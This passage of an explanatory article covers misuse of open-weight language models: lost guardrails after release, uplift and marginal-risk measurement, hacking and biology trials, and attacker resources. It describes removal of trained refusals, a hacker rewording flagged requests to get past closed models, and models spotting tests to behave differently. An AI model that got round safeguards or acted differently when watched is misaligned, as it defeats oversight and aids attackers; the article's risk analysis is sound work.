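# Misuse of open-weight language models by individuals, organised groups and states

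## What changes when a model's weights are published

An open-weight language model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that produces text and computer code, and whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run, alter and copy. Companies in China, the United States and France publish such models, and researchers, businesses and hobbyists use them for ordinary work. Criminals, terrorists and governments can also use them, out of the developer's sight, for purposes that a service such as ChatGPT would try to block. How much they gain depends partly on what the developer gives up by publishing the weights.

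A language model's weights are a list of billions or even trillions of numbers. During training, the model predicts a piece of text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. This process repeats over an enormous body of text. When a user types a request, a computer combines the words with the weights in a long series of calculations to produce the reply. Training is the expensive part. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that the British government published in February 2026. Once training is finished, the weights are files that can be copied for almost nothing.

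The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weight files on its own computers. Customers send requests to the model through a chat window or a programming interface that connects their own software to it. Some of these developers also let customers adapt a model to a particular task, but the adapted copy stays on the developer's machines. An open-weight developer puts the weight files on a public website.

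Many people call open-weight models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with what others need to rebuild it, whereas most open-weight developers don't release their training data or training code. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The difference hardly matters for misuse because, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), access to the weights is what lets someone adapt a model to a new purpose.

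### The main open-weight families of 2026

Developers release models in families, which are successive versions under one name. Lambert and Brand (2026) followed about 1,500 open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) that Chinese models held most of the top places by popularity on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models, in the autumn of 2026. According to the same article, the best open models are two to five months behind comparable closed ones on some tests.

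| Maker | Country | Family | A release of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Kimi K3 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| Z.ai | China | GLM | GLM-5.3 |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning |
| Thinking Machines Lab | United States | Inkling | Inkling-2-Mini |
| Meta | United States | Muse-Glimmer | Muse-Glimmer-30B |

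Mistral, a French company, and Reflection, an American one, also released open models that autumn. OpenAI, which otherwise sells closed models, released two open-weight language models called gpt-oss in August 2025, its first since 2019. Other people adapt open models and publish the results. Hugging Face hosts more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen alone.

### Three ways to run one

The most private way to use an open-weight model is to run it on one's own hardware. The hardware needed depends on the model's size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At one byte per parameter, that is 2.8 terabytes, far more than a desktop computer holds in memory. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, so at the same rate it needs about 27 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end graphics processor,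 the kind of chip that does most AI computing. A smaller machine limits the user to less capable models. On an index that combines many tests, Mozilla found that the best model for one server scored ten points below the top score, and the best model for one graphics processor scored twenty-three points below it.

Models with under one billion parameters account for 83% of the downloads Hugging Face has recorded for models of known size, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Download totals are therefore a poor guide to how many people run the powerful models.

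Someone without the necessary hardware can rent a machine in a cloud company's data centre, copy the weights onto it and run the model there. The cloud company knows who pays the bill and can end the contract, but the requests and replies do not pass through any AI service that it operates.

The third way is through a hosting provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells access to them. The customer never handles the weights, so using the model is much like using a closed one. A good deal of use takes this form. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests on to many models. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models that handled the most text there in August 2026 were open-weight. That figure excludes people who went directly to a provider or ran a model at home.

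### The guardrails that end at release

The developer of a closed model uses several safeguards against misuse. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests and uses separate programs to filter both requests and replies. It also monitors accounts for patterns that no single request would reveal, and bans customers who abuse the service. If the model turns out to be faulty, the developer can replace it for everyone at once or withdraw it. Companies combine these measures because each of them sometimes fails, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past well-defended models at a high rate. Developers' control over closed models is therefore imperfect, but they have very little control over a model once its weights are published.

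The trained refusals are the only one of these guardrails stored in the weights, so they are downloaded with them. The others are part of the service around the model, and each stops applying for a different reason.

Filters are separate software from the model, so once the weights are published, whoever runs the model decides whether to run a filter too. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) still think it is worth publishing a filter alongside the weights, because it prevents accidents and deters unsophisticated users.

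Once a model's weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, because their requests don't reach the developer's computers. The developer cannot see patterns of abuse, and after an attack it has no records with which to trace the misuse to a person. It also cannot ban users, because they have no account to close. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and someone who prefers the original because of its faults has no reason to switch.

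A model still has its trained refusals when its weights are published, but a person who has the weights can remove the refusals, often easily, as the British government's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). That person can then publish the modified model. Tse and colleagues stress this because one skilled person's work can then serve many people who could not have done it themselves.

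Some developers attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, but a licence is a legal promise and places no technical restriction on the files. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though its terms prohibited military use. A licence can still deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but it seems unlikely to stop anyone who already plans to commit a crime.

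A hosting provider can restore several of the lost safeguards. Requests pass through its computers, as they would through a closed developer's, so it can install filters, keep records, check who its customers are, close accounts and stop offering a model. Tse and colleagues regard the platforms that distribute models and the companies that deploy them as the main remaining points of control. The developer is often a host itself. Moonshot, for example, sells access to Kimi K3 at a third of the price of Claude Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, and has the same powers over that service as any closed developer. But a provider's rules bind only its own customers. Someone whom one provider turns away can try a less strict one, or rent a machine and load the weights.

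### Why release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and notes that if gpt-oss-120b had shown a comparable fault, OpenAI would have had no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already had.

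Download sites can delist a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual malicious users, who may not find another copy. Delisting does not stop motivated users, because they can look for a copy that someone else has posted or use one saved earlier. The files also cross national borders freely, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a concern that all countries share.

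A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back, so the period just before release is especially important. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, the company tested the model, worked on its safety controls and gave access only to selected security partners. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

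Tse and colleagues present Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing the weights as an example of responsible staged release, but Z.ai co-wrote their framework, so it is partly praising its own work. The delay let some defenders examine the model before attackers had it, and gave Z.ai a last chance to change its mind. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. As the article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* correctly notes, their restriction is permanent, while Z.ai's was temporary. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls who uses the model and cannot keep a register of users.

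### What open release offers

The case for publishing weights is strong, and it does not depend only on claims by the companies that publish them. AISI, which tests models for danger, lists many of the same benefits as Mozilla, which campaigns for openness.

The clearest benefit of publishing a model's weights is privacy. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential records to an outside company. The model also works without an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone.

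Open models are also cheap. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 69% at an average of $3.99 per task, and Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41, according to 凤凰网. Someone who runs a model themselves pays only for the computing, though that can be expensive. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla, 27% named infrastructure as a major difficulty with open models, and developers got open models into finished products less often than closed ones.

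Anyone who builds on a model for years can keep using a downloaded copy unchanged, whereas the seller of a closed model can change it, raise its price or retire it. Governments and companies outside the United States and China can also adapt an open-weight model to local languages and needs without a foreign firm's permission. Network defenders can study, adapt and run such a model on their own systems when they look for weaknesses or respond to an attack.

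Researchers gain the most distinctive advantage, because some work on how models function internally, including work on making them safer, requires the weights rather than just access through a chat window or programming interface. At the latest editions of the three leading machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered papers that used only closed ones by three to one. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about its model, though they cannot repeat the training without the training data.

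Several of these benefits are inseparable from the loss of guardrails. Nobody outside the hospital can see what its machine is doing, which keeps its records private, but an attacker's requests are hidden in the same way. Nor can any company take the model away from a university or a criminal group that has a copy.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that the benefits of publishing a model's weights may outweigh the added risk if the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Tse and colleagues cite this conclusion but leave out the condition about capability. The omission matters because their framework is about models at or near the frontier, which are least likely to meet that condition.

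## How uplift and marginal risk are measured

Whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous depends partly on what people can already do without it. Researchers use the word uplift for the difference the model makes. For a particular actor attempting a particular task, it is the chance of success with the model minus the chance of success with the best alternative:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best alternative)

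Uplift is the probability that someone succeeds with a model's help minus the probability that they succeed with the best alternative, which might be a search engine, an existing hacking tool or another AI model. Someone who has a 10% chance of breaking into a network with the best alternative, and a 25% chance with the model's help, gets an uplift of 15 percentage points.

Each term in the formula must be defined before anyone can measure it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, studied uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They argue that researchers should decide in advance who counts as a non-expert, what the comparison group may use, which parts of an attack the study covers and how large a difference matters. Their own comparison group had a search engine.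 They also measured help with writing a plan from scratch separately from help with improving an existing plan, since a model may be better at one than the other.

### Who gains from the same model

An expert who already succeeds nine times in ten can gain ten percentage points at most. A novice who nearly always fails can gain much more if the model supplies the missing skill. A trial that AISI commissioned from the American research organisation RAND fits this pattern. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) set 157 people a series of hacking challenges and gave half of them access to leading closed models. On the easiest complete attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically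 significant, meaning that chance could explain them.

On a harder task, experts can gain more from AI than novices do. A novice may still fail because they don't know what to ask for or can't tell a working answer from a wrong one, while an expert can correct the wrong answer and finish the job. If a task is hard enough, nobody gains. Almost none of RAND's participants completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

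Which teams appear to gain most from AI can also depend on what researchers count. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others overall but only 1.69 times among the top 5%, which suggests that weaker teams gained most. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) covered the same contest but compared the number of tasks completed in a fixed time. On that measure, AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Neither comparison measures uplift cleanly, because teams that enter a contest with AI may differ from the rest in other ways.

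### Capability, willingness and harm

Capability is what a model can do in a test, and it can be high where uplift is low. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) points out that this left open whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a later trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. Those with AI did not do significantly better on the full set of core tasks than those with only the internet, although the trend was in their favour. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that on biology tasks done at a computer, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Laboratory work probably depends more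 on manual skills that written advice can't easily supply.

Willingness is whether the model answers. Even a capable model gives little uplift if it refuses, and a willing model gives little if its answer is wrong. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with their guardrails on, and may understate the uplift the same models could give without them. For an open-weight model, it is more useful to test a version with its guardrails removed, since a determined attacker can obtain one.

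Harm depends on two further quantities, the number of attempts and the damage that each success causes:

added harm = attempts × uplift × damage per success

All the numbers in the following example are invented, and damage is in arbitrary units. In it, a new model helps both individuals, who make many weak attempts, and organised groups, which make a few strong ones.

| Attackers | Attempts | Success without the model | Success with it | Damage per success | Added harm |
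|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,000 | 1% | 3% | 1 | 20 |
| Groups | 10 | 50% | 60% | 50 | 50 |
| Groups, if each success does less damage | 10 | 50% | 60% | 10 | 10 |

The model triples the individuals' chance of success but raises the groups' chance by only a fifth. The groups still add more harm if each of their successes causes 50 units of harm. At 20 units the two add the same amount, and at 10 the individuals add more. The number of attempts matters as much as the harm from each success. If the model also leads individuals to make 2,000 attempts instead of 1,000, their expected harm rises from 10 to 60. That increase of 50 equals what the groups add in the original case.

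*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because ratios hide the size of the underlying risk. For example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Uplift concerns one actor and one task, whereas marginal risk concerns how the decision to publish a model's weights affects society as a whole. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technologies, such as web search.

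The choice between those baselines can greatly change the measured marginal risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker succeeds 10% of the time with a search engine and 27% of the time with a modified open-weight model. If a closed model's guardrails stop the attacker, leaving only the search engine, publishing the weights adds 17 percentage points. If the attacker can get round the guardrails and succeed 25% of the time with the closed model, publishing adds only 2. The marginal risk of an open model therefore depends on how well other companies' guardrails work, which is why Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe.

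A baseline also moves if every developer compares its new model with the models already available. Each release may then add little while the total risk climbs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" problem and notes that developers don't share a common baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises a related worry that if companies count the models their competitors are expected to release, each could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before any of these models existed, would show the accumulated increase but not how much one more release adds.

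### The six-step framework

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system and how before deciding what to protect. They applied it to searching software for security flaws with AI. Their answers describe the situation in early 2024.

| Step | What the analyst works out | Answer for automated searches for flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Individual hackers, small groups and state-backed attackers |
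| Existing risk | How serious the misuse is without open models | Attackers already use automated tools, some of them free |
| Existing defences | What already limits the damage | Several layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model |
| Ease of defence | How defenders can respond to the addition | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws |
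| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Defenders continue to have better access to the best tools, and use them |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They added that closed models might not be much safer for this purpose, because a company cannot easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from a defender doing the same.

They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had made it easy for people without special skills to produce such pictures, victims had already suffered, and good defences were hard to find. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, so this finding against open models is some reassurance that the framework is fair.

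The group then used the six steps to check earlier research. It took one study for each of seven types of misuse:

- spear-phishing, which is fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim
- cyberattacks
- disinformation
- biological weapons
- scams that use cloned voices
- sexual images made without consent
- child sexual abuse material

Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. Four of them gave no evidence of what open models added to the existing risk. Among these, the studies of cyberattacks and biological weapons also didn't set out the existing risk, so they had no baseline. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. It may describe a real danger without showing that open release makes it worse.

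Seven studies are a small sample, but researchers still make the same complaint. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear how much risk open models add beyond that of closed models.

The framework's designers acknowledge that it leaves out the benefits of release, so it cannot show whether a developer should publish a model. They also acknowledge that it covers only the kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of.

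### What the US government concluded in 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, applied the idea of marginal risk to policy. It recommended that the government monitor risks from open-weight models but not restrict the models then available, because "current evidence is not sufficient" (NTIA 2024, quoted by PBS).

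NTIA's safety chapter, *Public Safety*, described the marginal risk of cyberattacks as unclear and likely to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's existing abilities. For CBRN weapons, it found that no model at the time, open or closed, offered uplift over sources on the internet. NTIA kept open the option of restricting later models. In the report's summary, it acknowledged that if it waited for proof, the evidence might arrive only after models with dangerous abilities had been released.

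The technical basis for that conclusion is now out of date, most clearly for cyberattacks. RAND's participants struggled with the harder challenges even with chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to work. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) later tested models from April 2026 on the same challenges, running them in Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model carry out commands on a computer. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge.

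Those were closed models. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattack capability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). On that estimate, open-weight models would have matched April's closed models by November. Novices' large gains on computer-based biology tasks also make NTIA's blanket statement about internet sources hard to defend, at least for desk-based work.

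This newer evidence is stronger on capability and uplift than on marginal risk. RAND's second study, for example, found that non-experts could get powerful help from closed models already on sale. If an open model offers the same help a few months later, the marginal risk of releasing it depends on how many attackers the closed models' guardrails would have stopped.

### Tests, trials and incidents

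Testing models is the quickest way to collect evidence, and researchers can repeat the tests whenever a new model appears. But testing a model by itself involves no human attacker, and the score may not reflect what an attacker needs. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attack a practice network by itself. It scored 76 points for the security problems it found, against an average of 26.75 for people working without AI, but it never broke into any machine on the internal part of the network. Many tests also use targets that nobody is defending, which Sperisen and colleagues consider a serious gap now that models can solve the simpler challenges. Tse and colleagues note that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

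A controlled trial with people measures uplift directly. Yu and colleagues also ran one, a rare example using an open-weight model. They matched 40 people into pairs with similar experience of penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find weaknesses, and gave one member of each pair the DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours. Thirteen of the 20 people with the model found a security problem on the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. Under the formula, the uplift is 65% minus 15%, or 50 percentage points. People with the model scored 65.95 on average, although the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

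This is good evidence that an open-weight model can give people with some relevant experience substantial uplift. It is weaker evidence about marginal risk, because the comparison group had no access to a language model. A second comparison group with access to a closed model would have helped measure that risk.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes other gaps in trials, based on interviews with 16 people who run them. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they study students or professionals with different motives. Each trial tests only one or two routes to an attack, and a null result for those doesn't rule out uplift on others. People in the comparison group may secretly use AI. A company may update a closed model partway through a study, but researchers using an open-weight model can avoid this by keeping the same downloaded copy throughout.

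Trials can also be too small or become outdated. Those that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and a trial that small can easily miss a moderate effect. A result that isn't statistically significant is therefore weak evidence that a model gives no uplift. By the time researchers publish, newer models may have overtaken the ones they tested, as happened to RAND within months. Users also become better at working with AI.

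Incident records cover real criminals, working defences and losses, but they have no comparison group. An investigator may establish that an attacker used a model without being able to tell whether the attack would have succeeded without it. The records are also incomplete. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers reveal little beyond their successes, and that victims sometimes keep quiet to protect their reputations.

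Anthropic scores misuse of its closed models by the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, using records of activity on its own services. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records for copies that other people run, so incident counts probably understate misuse of open models relative to closed ones.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

In a project led by the research group SaferAI, Murray and colleagues tried to combine these kinds of evidence into estimates of harm. They modelled nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates annual damage by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The invented example above used the same calculation, but started from the total number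 of attempts instead of multiplying attackers by attempts per attacker.

Researchers have estimated an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and multiplying the chances of completing each step. Small improvements at each step can therefore produce a larger one overall. If an attacker's chance at each of five steps rises from 80% to 90%, the overall chance of success rises from 33% to 59%.

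The team used incident data and expert review to set the baseline, a world in which attackers get negligible help from AI. It then had to convert a model's scores on two hacking tests into changes in the four quantities. No existing trials could supply those conversions, so nine cybersecurity specialists estimated them for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. The specialists discussed their answers and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate the experts. A computer then drew thousands of possible values from the estimates to produce a range of likely damage.

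The AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, but it did not consistently rise or fall with attacker skill. None of the four quantities explained most of the increase across the scenarios, so a study that measures only the chance of success could miss much of the added harm.

The estimates fell for espionage by states and for ransomware attacks on large companies, but this offers little reassurance. The simulated experts thought AI might hinder skilled attackers, but the averages also fell because their ranges were narrower than those in the baseline. Where human and simulated experts judged the same scenario, the humans expected far larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large.

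Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models leave out any improvement in defences, and the AI abilities they treat as current are now more than a year old. Their "efficacy uplift" is a ratio of two probabilities of success, so it isn't comparable with a difference in percentage points.

The risk models' assumption that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities is especially useful for studying open-weight models, because attackers would have that access with a modified model. But the baseline is a world without useful AI, so the results estimate how much AI as a whole adds to cybercrime. Estimating the marginal risk of open release would require rerunning the risk models with closed AI, including its guardrails, as the baseline.

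## The range of malicious actors, from individuals to states

The SaferAI project estimated harm partly from the number of attackers and how often each one tries, both of which depend on who the attackers are. Most people who might misuse an open-weight model fall into six types. Low-skilled individuals act alone with little training. Skilled individuals also act alone, but could do much of the work without AI. Organised groups include criminal groups, which want money, and terrorist organisations, which use violence for a political or religious cause. State actors include state-backed groups, which work for a government from outside it, and state agencies, such as armies and intelligence services, which are part of the government.

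AI companies often describe malicious actors vaguely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic, an American company, specified an attacker who had the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had mostly published nothing on the subject, although they lose the most control over their models after release. Tse and colleagues have since sorted users by what they can do to a model, from ordinary people who rely on published tools to actors with the means of a developer's own team.

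Zhang grades attackers on six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Separate grades are useful because an attacker can be strong on one attribute and weak on the rest. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives figures, which RAND first published in 2024, for the people, money and time behind a single operation. The paper is about the theft of AI companies' secrets, but the figures are a reasonable guide to attackers' resources in general. The third column below gives them as approximate upper limits, and the other columns are broad generalisations.

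| Actor | Skill | People, money and time | Hardware for running a model | Need for secrecy | Existing alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled individual | Limited | 1 person, $1,000, several days | Laptop or gaming computer | High, but often careless | Search engines, closed chatbots, ready-made tools |
| Skilled individual | Professional | 1 person, $10,000, several weeks | A few graphics processors, or a rented machine | High | Own expertise, public tools, closed models |
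| Criminal group | Experienced specialists | 10 people, $1 million, several months | Rented or hijacked servers | Enough to avoid arrest and keep earning | Bought tools, stolen passwords, hired experts |
| Terrorist organisation | Uneven | As for a criminal group, but usually much less | Mostly ordinary computers | Very high until the attack | Simple weapons, trained members |
| State-backed group | Specialists in several fields | 100 people, $10 million, a year | Data-centre machines | High, so that the government can deny involvement | Custom tools, state money, legal protection |
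| State agency | Leading experts | 1,000 people, $1 billion, several years | Its own data centres | Very high, even about what interests it | Its own models, spies, undisclosed software flaws |

Only a few operations by the most capable states reach the figures in the last row. Many intelligence agencies usually work at the level of the row above.

Terrorist organisations are the hardest to place because their resources and patience vary widely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the well-resourced ones beside crime syndicates, but most plots are cheap. Zhang cites an analysis of forty plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Planning took ten days or less in about one in five American cases with usable dates, and more than three years in a few.

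### What each would want from an open model

Attackers can get much of what they want from closed models, which can also write code, translate, summarise stolen documents and draft convincing emails. The best closed models are more capable than open ones, and their guardrails do not always stop attackers, because many of these requests look like ordinary work. In a June 2026 security newsletter, *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren describes a young man in Ethiopia who used two closed models to break into at least 14 companies and reworded the few requests they flagged.

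An open model run at home particularly appeals to low-skilled individuals because it needs no account and leaves no log with an AI company. But offenders still leave traces on the systems they attack, in their purchases and in their messages. The man in Uren's account gave investigators his full name and location by editing his CV on a server he had hacked, which a more private model would not have prevented.

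A skilled individual can make fuller use of the weights. Tse and colleagues think a skilled developer with one machine and public tools can alter a model, which would let them weaken its refusals and adapt it to a speciality. Secrecy is also especially valuable to someone looking for unknown flaws in software, because the developer of a closed model could see such a flaw in a customer's requests and warn the software's maker, who would fix it. Uren judged in June 2026 that open-weight models could not yet run whole hacking campaigns on request but did speed up experts' work.

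Criminal groups want to attempt fraud cheaply and at scale, because a fraud that rarely succeeds can still be profitable if each attempt costs almost nothing. Suppose a group wants a million scam messages of 300 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). Thunder Compute, a company that rents out computers, lists hosted access to Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens, so the messages would cost $4,500 to generate. A closed model at three times the price would cost $13,500. A group with hundreds of thousands of dollars can afford either, so price is a weak reason to choose an open model for this job. Price matters more for tasks that use far more tokens, such as having a model search software for flaws for weeks.

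Uninterrupted access is probably a better reason. The developer of a closed model can close the account halfway through if it notices the million messages, but no developer can cut off a group that runs the model on its own hardware. A scam message is also simple enough for a small model to write, and the group could run one on a single graphics processor.

Logs of its model use pose a greater risk to a terrorist organisation than to a fraudster, because one alert to the police before an attack can end the plot. Its members can share an open-weight model in person and use it offline. They might also want a modified model that helps with subjects closed models refuse. An open-weight model has little advantage for translation, because a closed model does it equally well and a request to translate a harmless-looking text reveals little. Many attacks also use simple methods that require no AI.

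States care most about control and secrecy. A state-backed group that uses a foreign company's closed model reveals its targets and methods to that company, which may tell its own government. A state agency may also want to train a model on classified documents, run it on a network with no outside connection and know that no foreign supplier can withdraw it. Open weights allow all of this. A government with a leading domestic AI company might get the same from a private installation of a closed model, so open weights probably matter more to governments without such a company.

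An early example of military interest came from China. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model from Meta into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. The Llama model had 13 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single graphics processor. The researchers described good results but did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Their work shows that people linked to the army wanted a model they could adapt, but gives little evidence of what the army gained. Chinese developers have since overtaken American ones in open-weight models, so a Chinese agency now has strong domestic models to start from.

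### The hardware barrier

The strongest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 in a compressed form that uses about half a byte for most of its 2.8 trillion parameters. The files total about 1.56 terabytes, according to the AI chipmaker AMD (2026). A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so someone would need about fifty of them just to hold the weights.

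AMD ran one copy of Kimi K3 on eight of its data-centre chips. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user reports running it on sixteen Nvidia chips in two servers. Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for commercial use, according to Northflank, a cloud company. Zhang prices the H100, an older Nvidia chip, at roughly $40,000. At that price, sixteen chips would cost about $640,000 before the servers, networking and electricity. That is about 64 times the budget of the skilled individual in the table, but a rich criminal group could afford it and a state agency could afford it easily.

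Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from frontier open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining the largest ones takes a great deal of computing power and expertise. This is a sound description of who can own such a system, but using one is much easier.

Renting the hardware avoids the purchase price. Thunder Compute advertises machines for Kimi K2.6 and K2.7, earlier and smaller models, from $1.09 an hour. Even if that price covers only one of the eight chips in a typical server, the whole server would cost less than $9 an hour. The renter still needs some technical skill, and the cloud company has a record of who paid. Using a model through a hosting provider takes almost no skill, but the provider can read the requests and close the account.

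Because of the hardware barrier, people with little money can't easily have both the strongest model and full privacy. They can use a frontier model on somebody else's computers or a smaller model privately at home. The barrier doesn't depend on any safety feature of the model, and it lasts only until someone with enough machines runs a modified frontier model and sells access to it, perhaps from a country whose police take little interest. Customers would need only an internet connection and a way to pay.

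Tse and colleagues stress that people can spread a model's abilities by publishing a modified copy. This works mainly for smaller models, because most ordinary users could not run one as large as Kimi K3. Spreading the abilities of the largest models requires a hosted service.

Customers of a criminal hosting service must trust the operator not to keep their requests, and police who find the servers can shut the service down for everyone at once. Experience with other criminal services suggests that a shutdown may not last. Uren recounts that in May 2024 an international police operation disrupted Bumblebee, a program that criminals use to install malware, and that Bumblebee was back by October. Criminals still lose time to such operations and become warier of one another.

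Smaller models also keep improving. Uren thinks the Ethiopian hacker could have automated his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. This is an expert's guess, since nobody reran the attacks to check. If it is right, hardware requirements no longer protect companies against routine hacking, though they may still limit private access to abilities that only the largest models have.

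### How Britain's NCSC grades attackers

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, draws on secret as well as public information. Its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, sorts attackers into three bands and predicts how much AI would help each over the following two years. The scale has four levels, from lowest to highest: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

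| Task | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
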